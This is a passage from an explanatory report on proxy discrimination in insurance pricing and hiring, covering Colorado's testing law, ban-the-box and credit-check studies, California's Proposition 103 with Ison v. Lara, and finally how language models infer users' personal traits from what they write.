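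The critics are right about the pressure, but some responses to it do not treat people differently by race or sex. Under Lindholm and colleagues' correction, an insurer uses sex to estimate the model, then charges a man and a woman with the same permitted facts the same price. A strict critic might still object that the insurer has taken sex into account. But if no one may look at the banned signal even to test a model, the two prices of 420 and 580 will look neutral.

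### Colorado makes insurers test

Car insurance is regulated mostly by the states, and Colorado has chosen a third approach. A 2021 law restricts insurers' use of outside data about consumers, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, education and occupation, and of algorithms that rely on such data. Whatever their intent, insurers must test for unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability, religion and several other traits, without waiting for a customer to sue.

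Under the law, a use of such data is unfair if the data or model correlates with a protected trait, its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and the outcome goes beyond what the relationship with losses and costs can reasonably justify. The last condition allows for actuarial fairness but doesn't specify how to measure that relationship, and an insurer that counted the whole difference between 420 and 580 as a relationship with losses would meet it.

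Regulators have had to write rules for each kind of insurance, beginning with life insurance. Rules on how life insurers must govern their models took effect in November 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. The insurance division also published a draft rule on testing in 2023. Life insurers don't usually know applicants' race, so the draft required them to estimate it from names and addresses. If approval rates for a minority group then differed from those for white applicants by five percentage points or more, the insurer would have to look for the variables responsible.

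Guessing people's race in order to protect them is uncomfortable, and wrong guesses make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are equally large, their approval rates are 90 and 82 percent, and the method assigns a quarter of each group to the other. The insurer would then measure rates of 88 and 84 percent, so the true gap of eight points would appear as four and fall below the threshold. A regulator can correct for such errors if it knows how common they are, as in the example with the phones.

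### Whether everything reveals everything

Banning particular signals would be pointless if any fact about a person could reveal any other. Some privacy scholars have come close to this conclusion about AI. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues that the evidence for the belief that one can infer "everything from everything" is much weaker than the headlines suggest.

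Some critics object mainly to what they call conceptual overfitting, in which developers force a complicated idea to fit whatever data they have. One well-known study paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, then trained a model to predict the results from the colours in their social media pictures. The model learned to predict questionnaire scores, which are not enough to establish that someone is depressed, because clinicians also rely on interviews, medical history and examinations. Another study inferred people's movements from a phone's motion sensor and then inferred their emotions from those movements, so errors in the first step could carry over into the second.

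Engelmann and Nissenbaum also question what accuracy figures prove. A model that predicts from faces whether Americans are Democrats or Republicans with 72 percent accuracy is wrong about more than one person in four. They write that nobody, including themselves, seems able to say how high the accuracy has to be. Researchers also often report accuracy on the same kind of data they used to build the model, and it may be lower on other data.

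The formula for omitted signals supports part of their case. If D is independent of X, then P(D = d | X) is the same for everyone, and no model, however powerful, can extract information about D from X. But small amounts of information can add up. If ten independent facts about a driver each multiply the odds that the driver is a man by 1.3, together they raise even odds to about 14 to 1.

Their objection is weaker against proxies in pricing, because sex is much easier to record than depression or political belief, and claims give the insurer a definite outcome to predict. The insurer also doesn't need to be right about each individual. Suppose that its permitted facts identify a driver's sex correctly 72 percent of the time, with equal numbers of men and women. Drivers identified as male will then cost 544 on average, and those identified as female 456. The inference can therefore change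 the premium by 88, even though it is too unreliable to establish a particular driver's sex.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that better inference weakens any law that protects only listed kinds of sensitive data. They would keep the list but also regulate who receives information, in what role and on what conditions. Under such rules, a doctor could infer a genetic risk from how often a patient is screened, but a life insurer with the same records could not act on that inference.

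## What happened after employers lost access to criminal and credit records

Many American job applications have a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. Hawaii passed the first law against such questions in 1998, and 37 states and 150 cities and counties had adopted some version of the policy, known as "ban the box", by 2021, according to *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024). Most of these laws only delay the question. In New Jersey, an employer may check an applicant's record after the first interview, and in New York City after making a conditional job offer. Some states also restrict employers' use of credit reports, beginning with Washington in 2007.

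Supporters of both kinds of law hoped to help people with bad records find work and, because those people are disproportionately Black, to narrow the racial gap in employment. Because each law hid criminal or credit records from employers in a particular place from a particular date, economists have treated the laws as natural experiments, comparing hiring before and after the change and between places with and without a law.

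### How hiding records can hurt people without them

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to an employer that will not hire anyone with a criminal record. In group A, 30 applicants have a record, and in group B, 10 do. Each interview costs the employer 40, and each applicant without a record is worth 50 to it on average. If the application form asks about records, the employer interviews the 160 people without one.

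If the employer can't ask about records until after the interview, it has to rely on group averages. Interviewing someone from group B brings in an average of 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is more than the interview costs, but interviewing someone from group A brings in only 0.7 × 50 = 35, which is less. The employer therefore interviews everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

| People interviewed | A, no record | A, record | B, no record | B, record |
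|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer sees records | 70 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Records hidden, interview costs 40 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Records hidden, interview costs 30 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 10 |

This is statistical discrimination. Seventy people without records lose an interview, and the only people with records who gain one are in group B. If interviews cost 30, the employer would interview everyone, so the harm depends on how much the groups differ and on the cost of an interview. In this example the later check still rules out everyone with a record, but supporters of the laws expect some employers to change their minds after meeting an applicant.

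If A and B are racial groups, an employer that refuses to interview group A breaks the law, because Title VII makes no exception for true generalisations. This is the reverse of the proxy problem in car insurance, because here the employer uses race, the forbidden fact, as a proxy for a record it cannot see.

### Fifteen thousand fictitious applications

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), Agan and Starr tested whether employers react this way. They sent 15,220 online applications for entry-level jobs, mostly at chain restaurants and shops, before and after New Jersey and New York City introduced their laws in 2015. The applicants were fictitious men aged about 21. In each period, the researchers aimed to send every store one application under a distinctively Black name and one under a distinctively white name. They randomly gave half of the applicants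 a conviction for a minor drug or property felony. They analysed 14,640 of the applications, counting callbacks (messages asking the applicant to get in touch).

Before laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, companies that asked called back 13.6 percent of applicants without a conviction and 8.5 percent of those with one. The racial gap in callbacks at these companies was small, but it grew after they removed the question.

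| Callbacks at companies that removed the question | Before, conviction | Before, no conviction | After, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 8.4% | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| White applicants | 8.8% | 13.8% | 15.0% |

Once employers could no longer ask about records, they seem to have assumed that white applicants had none and that Black applicants might have one. Callbacks rose generally between the two periods, so some of the change was unrelated to the laws. To allow for this, Agan and Starr compared the companies that removed the question with companies whose forms the laws had not changed, mostly because they had never asked about records. White applicants' advantage in callback rates grew from 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points in the first group and shrank from 2.7 to 2.2 points in the second, a difference of 3.7 points between the two changes. In the published version, *Ban the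 Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more afterwards.

Men with convictions received more callbacks, but the gain was much larger for white men than for Black men, and Black men without convictions received fewer. The racial gap therefore widened partly because white applicants with records did better. After adjusting for the general rise in callbacks, Agan and Starr estimate that the callback rate fell by about two percentage points for Black applicants and rose by about two for white applicants.

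The employers' inference was probably inaccurate. In a national survey of men aged 18 to 25 without a higher education degree, 29.4 percent of Black men and 24.7 percent of white men had a conviction. At those rates, an interview in the earlier example would be worth 35.3 to the employer for a Black applicant and 37.7 for a white applicant, so the employer would have reason to treat the groups differently only if an interview cost between those two amounts. Education predicts convictions much better than race does. Among young men without a degree, 43 percent of those with a GED, an alternative to the high-school diploma, had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18 percent of those with a diploma. Agan and Starr had also randomly varied whether applicants had a GED or a diploma, and found that employers gave this no significant weight before or after the laws. They conclude that employers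 exaggerated the racial difference in convictions.

Weighting the changes in the table by the survey's conviction rates gives an overall fall in the callback rate of about 0.4 points for Black men and a rise of about 2.4 points for white men. Black men are more likely to have convictions, but any gain for those with records was too small to raise the rate for Black men as a whole. The study can't show how many of these callbacks would have led to jobs, because the applicants were fictitious.

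### Employment surveys that disagree

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, used the Current Population Survey, a monthly American household survey, from 2004 to 2014. They estimated how employment among men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree changed when their area adopted a ban-the-box law, compared with men elsewhere. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men and, less certainly, by 2.3 points among Hispanic men. It did not change among white men overall.

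Two findings fit the theory of statistical discrimination. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to work, as one would expect if employers were avoiding people who might have been in prison recently rather than Black workers in general. The losses were also larger when national unemployment was high and employers had plenty of other applicants. But the analysis measures net effects on whole groups and does not identify who had a record, so it can't show whether people with records gained.

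Later work casts doubt on the fall in employment. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen coded the laws. The CPS results hardly changed, but the American Community Survey (ACS), which has a much larger sample, no longer showed a detectable effect. Doleac and Hansen preferred the CPS partly because the ACS changed its employment questions in 2008, though they also found losses among young Black men in ACS data from 2008 onwards. Burton and Wasser could not explain the disagreement by differences in the surveys' samples or weighting. If the laws had reduced employment by as much as the CPS suggests, the ACS should have been more likely to detect it because of its larger sample.

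Kaestner and Wang extended the CPS analysis to 2019. They found a fall in employment of three to four percentage points among young Black men up to 2014, similar to Doleac and Hansen's estimate, but then a rise of two points between 2014 and 2019. Over the whole period they found no statistically significant effect. The timing fits the theory poorly, because few laws covered private employers before 2014, and the effect should have grown as more laws did. The earlier fall also came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs, and there seem to be too few of those jobs to account for it.

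A tighter labour market could explain part of the change, since employers who need staff can't easily ignore whole groups. Kaestner and Wang also suspect that many employers ignored the laws. They cite research from Minneapolis–St Paul, where 21 percent of businesses still asked about criminal records on their forms in 2016. In Agan and Starr's experiment, by contrast, 3.6 percent of applications still asked about records after the laws took effect, down from 36.6 percent. Agan and Starr's result is therefore good evidence of how private employers reacted in the first few months, but the surveys do not establish that young Black men lost jobs across the country.

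### Whether people with records got jobs

An applicant with a criminal record can receive more callbacks and still not be hired. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) examined the stages after the callback, using data from the University of Texas Medical Branch. In September 2014 the Medical Branch voluntarily stopped asking about convictions before making a conditional offer. It also limited the reasons for withdrawing an offer after the background check.

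The data cover 22,946 applications between July 2012 and December 2018. The new policy was associated with little or no change in how often people with records received conditional offers, and they were no more likely to pass the final check. Offers to people with drink-driving convictions may have fallen slightly, possibly because hiring managers started relying more on personality traits associated with such convictions. The data did not include race, so the study could not test for racial discrimination. The policy also applied to every job at once, so there was no comparison group, and the applicants were better educated than the general population.

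Evidence from other places is mixed. In Weiss and colleagues' summary of earlier research, people with records earned slightly less after Massachusetts passed its law, and Seattle's law did not affect their employment. But nationally, ban-the-box laws were associated with a 4 to 18 percent rise in public-sector employment among people with records, and employment also rose in some sectors for residents of high-crime areas.

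City governments have reported larger gains. *Racial Profiling in Hiring* (Emsellem and Avery, 2016) cites a 33 percent rise in the number of people with records hired by the District of Columbia after its 2014 law. In Durham, North Carolina, such hiring rose sevenfold in four years. The paper was written for the National Employment Law Project, which supports these laws. Some of the gains may have come from a growing workforce or from more people with records applying, and a city that wants to hire them may do so even without a ban.

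The type of offence probably matters, too. *Beyond the record*, a 2026 article about British employers, warns that people with convictions for violent or sexual offences may still be rejected later, after their hopes have risen. Agan and Starr's applicants had a single minor conviction, so their results provide little evidence about these cases.

### Bans on credit checks

Credit scores predict car insurance claims, but it is less clear that they predict job performance. In *No More Credit Score*, Clifford and Shoag (2016) report that, according to industry surveys, 47 percent of employers used credit information to screen applicants. They also note that earlier research had suggested credit scores were uncorrelated with employees' performance. If that is right, a ban should do employers little harm and help people whom the checks had excluded for no good reason.

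Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate instead that bans on employer credit checks lowered the rate at which Black jobseekers found work by 3 percentage points. They also find that the bans made newly hired Black workers more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, by 4 percentage points in the working-paper version. An early draft, whose abstract Public Citizen published, used state unemployment-insurance records and Current Population Survey data that followed people over time. We would expect more involuntary job losses if employers had lost useful information and were making worse matches, so the increase is some evidence that credit reports did predict something about work.

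Bartik and Nelson argue that Black applicants would lose from a ban on employer credit checks, despite having lower credit scores on average, because the effect depends on how precise credit reports are compared with the employer's other information, and not necessarily on group averages. They estimate that interviews and other screening tools give employers less reliable information about Black applicants, so credit reports matter more for them.

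A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that ability is normally distributed with the same average and a variance of 1 in two groups. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Credit reports have a precision of 1 in both groups. Interviews also have a precision of 1 in group B, but only ⅓ in group A. If P is the total precision of the signals an employer can see, its best estimates of applicants' ability have this variance:

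variance of estimates = P ÷ (1 + P)

With less information, the employer's estimates of ability stay closer to the average. If it hires everyone whose estimate is at least half a standard deviation above average, it hires fewer people from each group after a ban.

| Share hired | Group A, noisy interviews | Group B, clearer interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and credit report | 25% | 27% |
| Interview only | 16% | 24% |

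Group A loses much more, although the two groups are equally able and their credit reports are equally informative. The strongest applicants in group A lose their best way to stand out.

Using credit bureau data and employment records, Clifford and Shoag estimate that bans on employer credit checks raised employment among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores, especially in government and better-paid jobs. But job advertisements began to ask for more education and experience, and workers with middling to low scores, those under 22 and Black workers did relatively worse. People under 22 have had little time to gain experience, so the bans could easily hurt them.

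Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found less favourable effects. A 2017 draft, *Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans*, estimated that job vacancies in the average county fell by about 12 percent relative to trend after a ban, and by more in counties where more people had poor credit. The 2019 version, *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, explains that vacancies were compared with those in jobs the bans exempt, typically jobs in which workers could easily embezzle or steal from customers. Vacancies in the two groups had not been diverging before the bans, so an unrelated trend is less likely to have caused the fall. The draft found no evidence that the bans improved the labour market. That is hard to reconcile with the gains Clifford and Shoag found in low-score areas, although the two projects measured different things, and employment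 can rise in some neighbourhoods while employers advertise fewer jobs overall.

### Banning the question and enforcing discrimination law

Agan and Starr's experiment gives legislators reason to reconsider ban-the-box laws if they wanted the laws to narrow the racial gap in hiring. It gives less reason to those who think people with an old conviction deserve a chance to explain it, because applicants with records did get more callbacks. They can regard the loss to Black men without records as a serious harm of the law and still think it unacceptable for an employer to throw away every form with a ticked box. Even if the laws had hurt nobody, an employer could still maintain that it was entitled to know about a theft conviction before interviewing a cashier.

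Emsellem and Avery argue that critics blame the laws for something employers are doing. They quote Victoria Lipnic, a Republican appointee to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, who said an employer who treats Black applicants as probable criminals "is patently violating federal civil rights law". They propose keeping the bans and also enforcing the law against racial discrimination.

Emsellem and Avery also point out that in Agan and Starr's experiment, raw callback rates rose for both Black and white applicants after the laws took effect. But callbacks were also rising at unaffected companies, and the estimated effect on Black applicants is negative after adjusting for that. Emsellem and Avery have a stronger case when they object to judging the laws only by young men without degrees, since Doleac and Hansen found gains for older Black men.

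Emsellem and Avery are right about who is at fault, but enforcement is difficult. An applicant who hears nothing from a restaurant can't know whom it did call. A government agency could send matched applications, as Agan and Starr did, but if callback rates were 15 percent for white applicants and 11 percent for Black ones, it would need about 1,100 applications from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. It could send that many to a large chain, but not to an individual restaurant. Emsellem and Avery also rely on the commission's 2012 guidance against blanket bans on hiring people with records. That guidance rests on disparate impact, which the commission has since stopped pursuing, although deliberately using race to guess whether someone has a record is still illegal.

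In a research brief, Agan and Starr call better enforcement "a difficult task historically" and say another possibility is larger tax credits for employers who hire people with records. In their paper, they also propose that employers hide applicants' names along with their records. Employers would usually learn an applicant's race at the interview, but by then they would already have incurred most of the expense they were trying to avoid.

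## Who decides, and why the answer differs by use and place

American insurers may legally price by sex in some states but not in others. In 2014 Avraham and colleagues published the first full survey of these differences. They reviewed the insurance statutes of all fifty states and Washington, D.C., along with any regulations or court decisions that interpreted them. They coded how each place treated nine characteristics (race, national origin, religion, gender, age, credit score, genetics, sexual orientation and postcode) in five kinds of insurance (health, life, disability, car and property). Across the 2,295 combinations of place, characteristic and insurance type, the laws ranged from express permission to an outright ban.

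Twenty-three states had no ban on using race in car insurance, and 17 had none in property insurance. For life, health and disability insurance, more than half of the 51 jurisdictions had none. Bans on other characteristics were rarer still. The researchers had predicted that every jurisdiction would forbid or strongly limit insurers' use of race, religion and national origin, and most insurance lawyers seem to have believed the same.

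| Characteristic | Kind of insurance | States with a ban in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Health | 15 |
| Gender | Car | 9 |
| Age | Car | 9 |
| Genetic test results | Disability | 6 |
| Postcode | Property | 2 |

The two states in the last row were Mississippi and Massachusetts, which seldom have much in common politically.

Even where no law specifically banned it, insurers may not have been charging by race. In the debates over credit scores, they told legislators that they did not even collect customers' race. The states' general ban on "unfair discrimination" may also apply, but people disagree about what it covers. Some courts and commentators think a price difference is unfair only if actuarial data can't justify it. Others reject that reading because it would let an insurer with good mortality tables charge Black customers more for life insurance. Congress has left most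 insurance regulation to the states, and Avraham and colleagues found no federal law that specifically stops car or life insurers from considering race.

### Three factors and a puzzle about race

In a second article, *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz argue that three factors explain much of the variation in the rules between characteristics and between kinds of insurance. The first is predictive power. Legislators are more likely to write a rule permitting or restricting a characteristic if it predicts losses, because insurers have no reason to use one that doesn't. The second is adverse selection. Legislators tend to permit a characteristic if banning it could bring in many high-risk buyers. The third is whether using the characteristic looks like illicit discrimination, meaning that insurers would be taking advantage of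 inequalities that exist outside insurance.

Legislators tend to ignore sexual orientation when they write car insurance rules because it doesn't predict crashes. Genetic tests do predict illness, and Congress and the states restrict their use in health insurance but hardly anywhere else. One possible reason is adverse selection, since someone with a bad test result can buy five times as much life insurance but usually can't collect twice on health insurance for the same operation. Adverse selection may also help explain why states regulate car and property insurance more strictly than life insurance. The law requires most drivers to have cover, and most mortgage lenders require it for the house, so low-risk customers can't easily leave when a ban on using a predictor raises their price.

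Race fits the explanation badly. Bans on using it were rarer in life insurance than in car insurance, even though race predicts how long Americans live and few people would deny that pricing by it is suspect. Avraham and colleagues point out that insurers avoid some useful predictors because they fear a public or regulatory backlash. Many car and life insurers ignore occupation, for example, and long-term care insurers generally ignored gender, although it makes a large difference to their costs. Legislators may have seen no need to ban something that no insurer would dare to do, but without a ban, customers have to rely on insurers' caution.

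By design, the explanation compares characteristics and kinds of insurance, not states, so it leaves out local politics and the strength of the insurance lobby. Those may be what someone needs to know about to understand why a rule differs between states. The third factor is also hard to test. If the best evidence that people consider a trait suspect is that legislatures keep banning its use, the explanation is circular.

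### What each body can do

Courts interpret laws they didn't write, in cases that others bring. In *Manhart*, Justice Stevens noted that Congress had included sex in its list of protected characteristics, and he left it to Congress to decide whether equal contributions were fair to men as a class. The European judges who ended pricing by sex took the aim of equal premiums from the directive they were reviewing. Judges can still impose a result that elected politicians oppose, as they did in the European case, where every participating government had argued against it. But they can't commission a study of what the result will cost or add an exception for annuities because it would be convenient.

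Insurance regulators know more about prices than anyone else outside the insurers. In California, every car insurer must file a plan that lists the facts it uses, and must support each price difference with records of past losses. Regulators can also act without a new statute. Colorado's insurance division, for example, announced in a bulletin that the state's ban on unfair discrimination covered sexual orientation in health insurance. However, a later head of the division could interpret the ban differently.

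Legislatures are best at writing exceptions, such as the model law's list of divorces, deployments and other events that excuse a poor credit record. A judge deciding one driver's case could not have written that list. A legislature can also phase a rule in, attach penalties and order a review after five years. But this flexibility lets organised interests help write the exceptions, and lets a later majority repeal the whole law, as Montana's did with its ban on pricing by sex.

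Voters can accept or reject a ballot measure but can't amend it, so it is a poor way to work out details. Oregon voters rejected a ban on credit scores after an expensive campaign by insurers. But voters can bind later officials, as California's did in 1988 with Proposition 103.

Most of the rules in this report name the signals that are forbidden and allow the rest. Proposition 103 instead names the facts a car insurer may use and forbids all others until a regulator approves them. Congress took the same approach to health insurance in 2010, listing permitted factors that included age, location and tobacco use but not gender. With such a list, nobody has to foresee the strange correlations a model may find, such as one between claims and grocery purchases. The drawback is that useful new signals take longer to come into use. California is still debating telematics, which drivers in other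 states have been able to choose for years.

### One state changes its mind about sex and marriage

California's Proposition 103 requires car insurers to base rates mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in that order. Any other factor must carry less weight and needs approval from the state's insurance commissioner, who may approve only those with "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". The measure also made insurers subject to the state's civil rights laws and, as the campaign group Consumer Watchdog notes, made the commissioner an elected official. Amending these provisions requires a two-thirds majority of the legislature.

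The three main factors have therefore stayed as voters set them, while the optional ones have depended on who was last elected commissioner. The California Court of Appeal's *Ison v. Lara* (2026) recounts how successive commissioners treated sex and marital status.

| Year | Commissioner | Sex of the driver | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | John Garamendi | Banned | Banned |
| 1996 | Chuck Quackenbush | Allowed | Allowed |
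| 2019 | Dave Jones | Banned | Allowed |
| 2026 | Ricardo Lara | Banned | Ban proposed |

Garamendi accepted that insurers commonly used both facts but called them undesirable because drivers could not control them. When he first proposed his rules, which also reduced the influence of a driver's address, Allstate replied that 54 percent of its good drivers would pay more and 63 percent of its other drivers would pay less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Rules Would Hike Cost for Most Drivers*. Quackenbush reversed the ban on using marital status because he believed the state's main civil rights law did not forbid its use. At the time, the only appeal court that had considered the question agreed with him.

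When Jones banned pricing by sex, he gave the same reason as Garamendi, that rates should depend on factors within a driver's control (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates*, 2019). The California Department of Insurance (2019) explained that he only had to delete sex from the list of optional factors, because the list is exhaustive.

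There were also doubts about how well insurers were using sex to predict risk. Consumer Watchdog cites tests in which GEICO almost always treated women as the higher risk and State Farm almost never did. Both companies could have been right about their own customers, but their disagreement gives a regulator reason to ask for better evidence. It doesn't support Jones's argument about control, which would apply even if all the companies agreed.

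The court dispute over marital status was almost entirely about norms. In 2022, Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers asked a court to make the commissioner withdraw the 1996 rule. They alleged that insurers charged them about $56 to $100 more than married drivers, but they did not dispute that marital status predicts losses. They argued that in 2005 the legislature had added marital status to the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars California businesses from discriminating. Farmers, a large insurer, joined the case on the commissioner's side.

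All three judges agreed that Proposition 103 requires insurers to obey the civil rights laws as later legislatures amend them, and that the commissioner may not approve rates that break those laws. But by its own terms, the Unruh Act gives nobody a right that is "conditioned or limited by law", and on 16 July 2026 two of the judges held that a valid regulation counts as law. In their view, the 1996 rule took precedence over the Act because the rule dealt specifically with car insurance and was already in force when the legislature amended the Act.

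Presiding Justice Alison Tucher dissented. She argued that a regulation is valid only if it fits the statute that authorises it, and that Proposition 103 now incorporates an Act that forbids discrimination by marital status. In her view, the majority had therefore assumed that the rule was valid in order to show that it was. She added that by the majority's logic the drivers would have won if Garamendi's rule had been in force in 2005 instead of Quackenbush's. This objection is hard to answer because the majority had already accepted that later amendments bind insurers.

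The commissioner had also argued that the Act forbids only arbitrary discrimination and that insurers have a legitimate business reason to follow the statistics. The majority did not rule on this argument, but Tucher rejected it, citing a 1985 case about a nightclub that gave women a discount. The California Supreme Court found the discount unlawful even though Ladies' Night brought in more money than any other night at the club. The Act's list of protected traits contains no exception for raising revenue or for matching prices to costs, although an insurer could reply that it is doing the second while the nightclub was doing the first.

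The judges did not decide whether unmarried drivers ought to pay more. Two months later, on 16 September, Lara proposed ending the practice his lawyers had defended. Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026) quotes him as saying that rates should not depend on circumstances that have "nothing to do with how someone behaves behind the wheel". The evidence about married drivers had not changed over the summer. A commissioner can consistently claim the power to allow a predictor and then choose to forbid it, but Lara's lawyers had also called the insurers' reasons legitimate.

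InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?* (2026) reports that insurers object to a ban on pricing by marital status because they say it measures risk. According to NBC Palm Springs' *If You're Single, Auto Insurers Can Legally Charge You More* (2026), they cite research that unmarried drivers have more collisions and a higher risk of injury, and typically charge them 5 to 15 percent more. A ban would also make married drivers subsidize unmarried ones. Suppose that half of an insurer's customers are married and pay 1,000 a year, while the rest pay 1,100. A single price of 1,050 would raise each married driver's premium by 5 percent. That increase is modest compared with the rise in young British women's quotes after the European ban on pricing by sex.

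Lara's reason would also rule out more than he proposes to ban. California still lets insurers consider a driver's academic standing, and grades are not driving behavior. The argument about control has a similar problem. Consumer Watchdog's founder Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103, says the voters wanted premiums based on factors within a person's control. Yet one of the three mandatory factors is years of experience, which a new driver can't increase through effort, whereas many people do choose whether to marry.

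As of 4 December, the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) listed no announcement about adopting the rule. Lara is due to leave office in January 2027, so the next commissioner may have to finish the rule or drop it.

### The same prediction for another purpose

Some rules forbid a particular use of a predictor but not the predictor itself. Suppose two drivers are each expected to cost an insurer 500 a year, and a model predicts that the first will renew at 560 while the second will leave if asked for more than 510. Airlines and hotels set prices using similar predictions every day, but Texas does not let insurers do so, however accurate the predictions are. Under its insurance code, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if it lacks a reasonable relationship to expected losses and expenses, and these two drivers have the same expected losses.

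The insurer's model predicts which customers are unlikely to compare quotes, but the rule requires prices to reflect expected costs, so making the model more accurate would not strengthen the insurer's case. Insurers also have little basis for objecting to the rule, because they defend their use of credit scores on the same principle of matching price to cost. The rule would still allow an insurer to charge people who never compare quotes more if they turned out to have more accidents.

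Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain forms of social scoring, in which an AI system evaluates people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a social setting unrelated to the one the data came from. It also applies, even within the same setting, if the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A lender can normally still score applicants on how they repaid earlier loans, because the data comes from the same setting.

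Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, a life insurer may not, for example, use an AI system to raise a person's premium based on spending details from their bank that have no bearing on eligibility for cover. But a car insurer may use a device that records speeding to charge a dangerous driver more, if the increase is proportionate.

The word "unrelated" is hard to interpret. An insurer could say that spending and mortality are related because one predicts the other. If a correlation were enough, the ban would never apply to an accurate score, so "related" has to mean something more. It might mean that the two settings share a cause, or that people could have expected data from one to be used in the other. The Americans in Kiviat's survey seem to have had a similar idea when most of them accepted credit scores in lending but not in car insurance.

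### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

Garamendi, Jones and Lara all wanted to shorten California's list, but none of them gave a reason that fits everything left on it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this is normal and often desirable. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a 1995 article in the Harvard Law Review, he observed that people who cannot agree on a theory of justice often agree on particular results. One person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and another because it might yield a medicine, and both can vote for the same law.

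Sunstein thought that judges in particular should aim for such agreements and keep their reasons modest. A judge who rules on narrow grounds decides against one side without telling it that its deepest beliefs are wrong. Narrow rulings also take less time and leave room for people to change their minds. He distinguished these agreements from a second type, in which people accept an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires in practice.

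The exceptions in the model law on credit scores are an example of the first type. A legislator may support the exception for divorce because the driver was not to blame for it, or because people should not have to stay in a bad marriage to protect their credit. An insurer may accept it because the alternative could be a ban. The five Canadian judges who upheld the genetic testing law likewise gave two different accounts of its purpose.

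The model law has lasted more than two decades, even though any state that copied it could have repealed its version by an ordinary vote. This is the best evidence for Sunstein's view in the insurance cases. Agreements of the second type, on a principle but not on how to apply it, look less stable. Justices Kavanaugh and Sotomayor both accepted that ethnicity alone can't justify an immigration stop, but disagreed about almost every stop in Los Angeles. Everyone in *Ison v. Lara* accepted that insurers must obey the civil rights laws, but the judges split on what that meant for unmarried drivers.

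Montana's ban on pricing by sex doesn't fit this division. It was very concrete and people could support it for many reasons, yet it was repealed after 36 years. One difference from the model law is that a ban on pricing by sex changes many customers' premiums every year, while an exception for bereaved or divorced drivers costs other customers so little that few will notice. How hard a rule is to change also matters. The European ban on pricing by sex rests on a charter that ordinary legislation can't override, and a two-thirds rule protects the core of Proposition 103, so their survival shows little about whether people agree with them. With so few cases, nobody can say how much of a settlement's durability comes from agreement, low cost or the difficulty of repeal.

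A more serious objection is that when legislators agree on a law but not on the reasons for it, they leave little guidance for new cases. Suppose a self-employed decorator loses half her customers for six months and falls behind on her credit card. The model law excuses the involuntary loss of a job for three months, but she still has some work. A legislator who cared about blame would excuse her, while one who wanted to limit insurers' costs would not. They could pass the law without settling that difference, so the decision is left to her insurer.

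Sunstein argued that judges can reason by analogy from cases people agree on, and turn to deeper principles only when they must. That works if everyone sees the same resemblance. In California, one person might want to ban insurers from using marital status because, like sex, it is a personal characteristic. Another might compare it with academic standing, which also indicates something about how settled a person's life is and which the state has allowed insurers to use since 1996. To choose between these comparisons, a commissioner needs a view about why insurers may no longer use sex.

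## What AI models infer about people, and which inferences people accept

A car insurer that wants to price by credit score has to obtain the score, but a company that runs a chatbot may not need to ask for personal facts like this. People describe their lives to chatbots while asking for help with other things, and the language model can infer much of what they leave out.

Suppose a woman wants help with a letter asking her landlord to accept this month's rent in two parts. She explains that the warehouse where she works cut her hours because she now spends three mornings a week at the hospital. She hasn't mentioned her income or her diagnosis, but the job, the lost hours and the late rent suggest a low income, and three hospital visits every week suggest dialysis, which many patients with kidney failure have on that schedule.

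Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. What people write depends partly on their circumstances, so a model predicts better if it learns how the two are connected. Each clue in the text multiplies the odds that the writer has a given trait, as with the immigration stops.

If one user in 500 is on dialysis, and dialysis patients are 2,000 times as likely as others to mention three hospital mornings a week, then a user's mention of them raises the odds that the user is on dialysis from 1 to 499 to about 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance. Training pushes a model's predictions in the same direction, though the model doesn't write out the calculation.

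Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe a two-step process in which a system extracts facts that the user stated, then draws conclusions from them. If a user mentions being a software engineer at Google, for example, the system may infer that the user earns $180,000 to $250,000. Many chatbots also keep notes on earlier conversations, so these facts can come from months of use. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reads only such notes and picks the most likely answer to each of 24 questions about the user, including age, sex and location.

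Researchers sometimes try to limit what a model may rely on. The instructions in *GraphProfiler* (2026) allow indirect clues to a person's age, such as the ages of their children, but forbid guessing from stereotypes. This distinction is hard to apply, because inferring a low income from warehouse work itself relies on a generalisation about warehouse workers.

### How often the models are right

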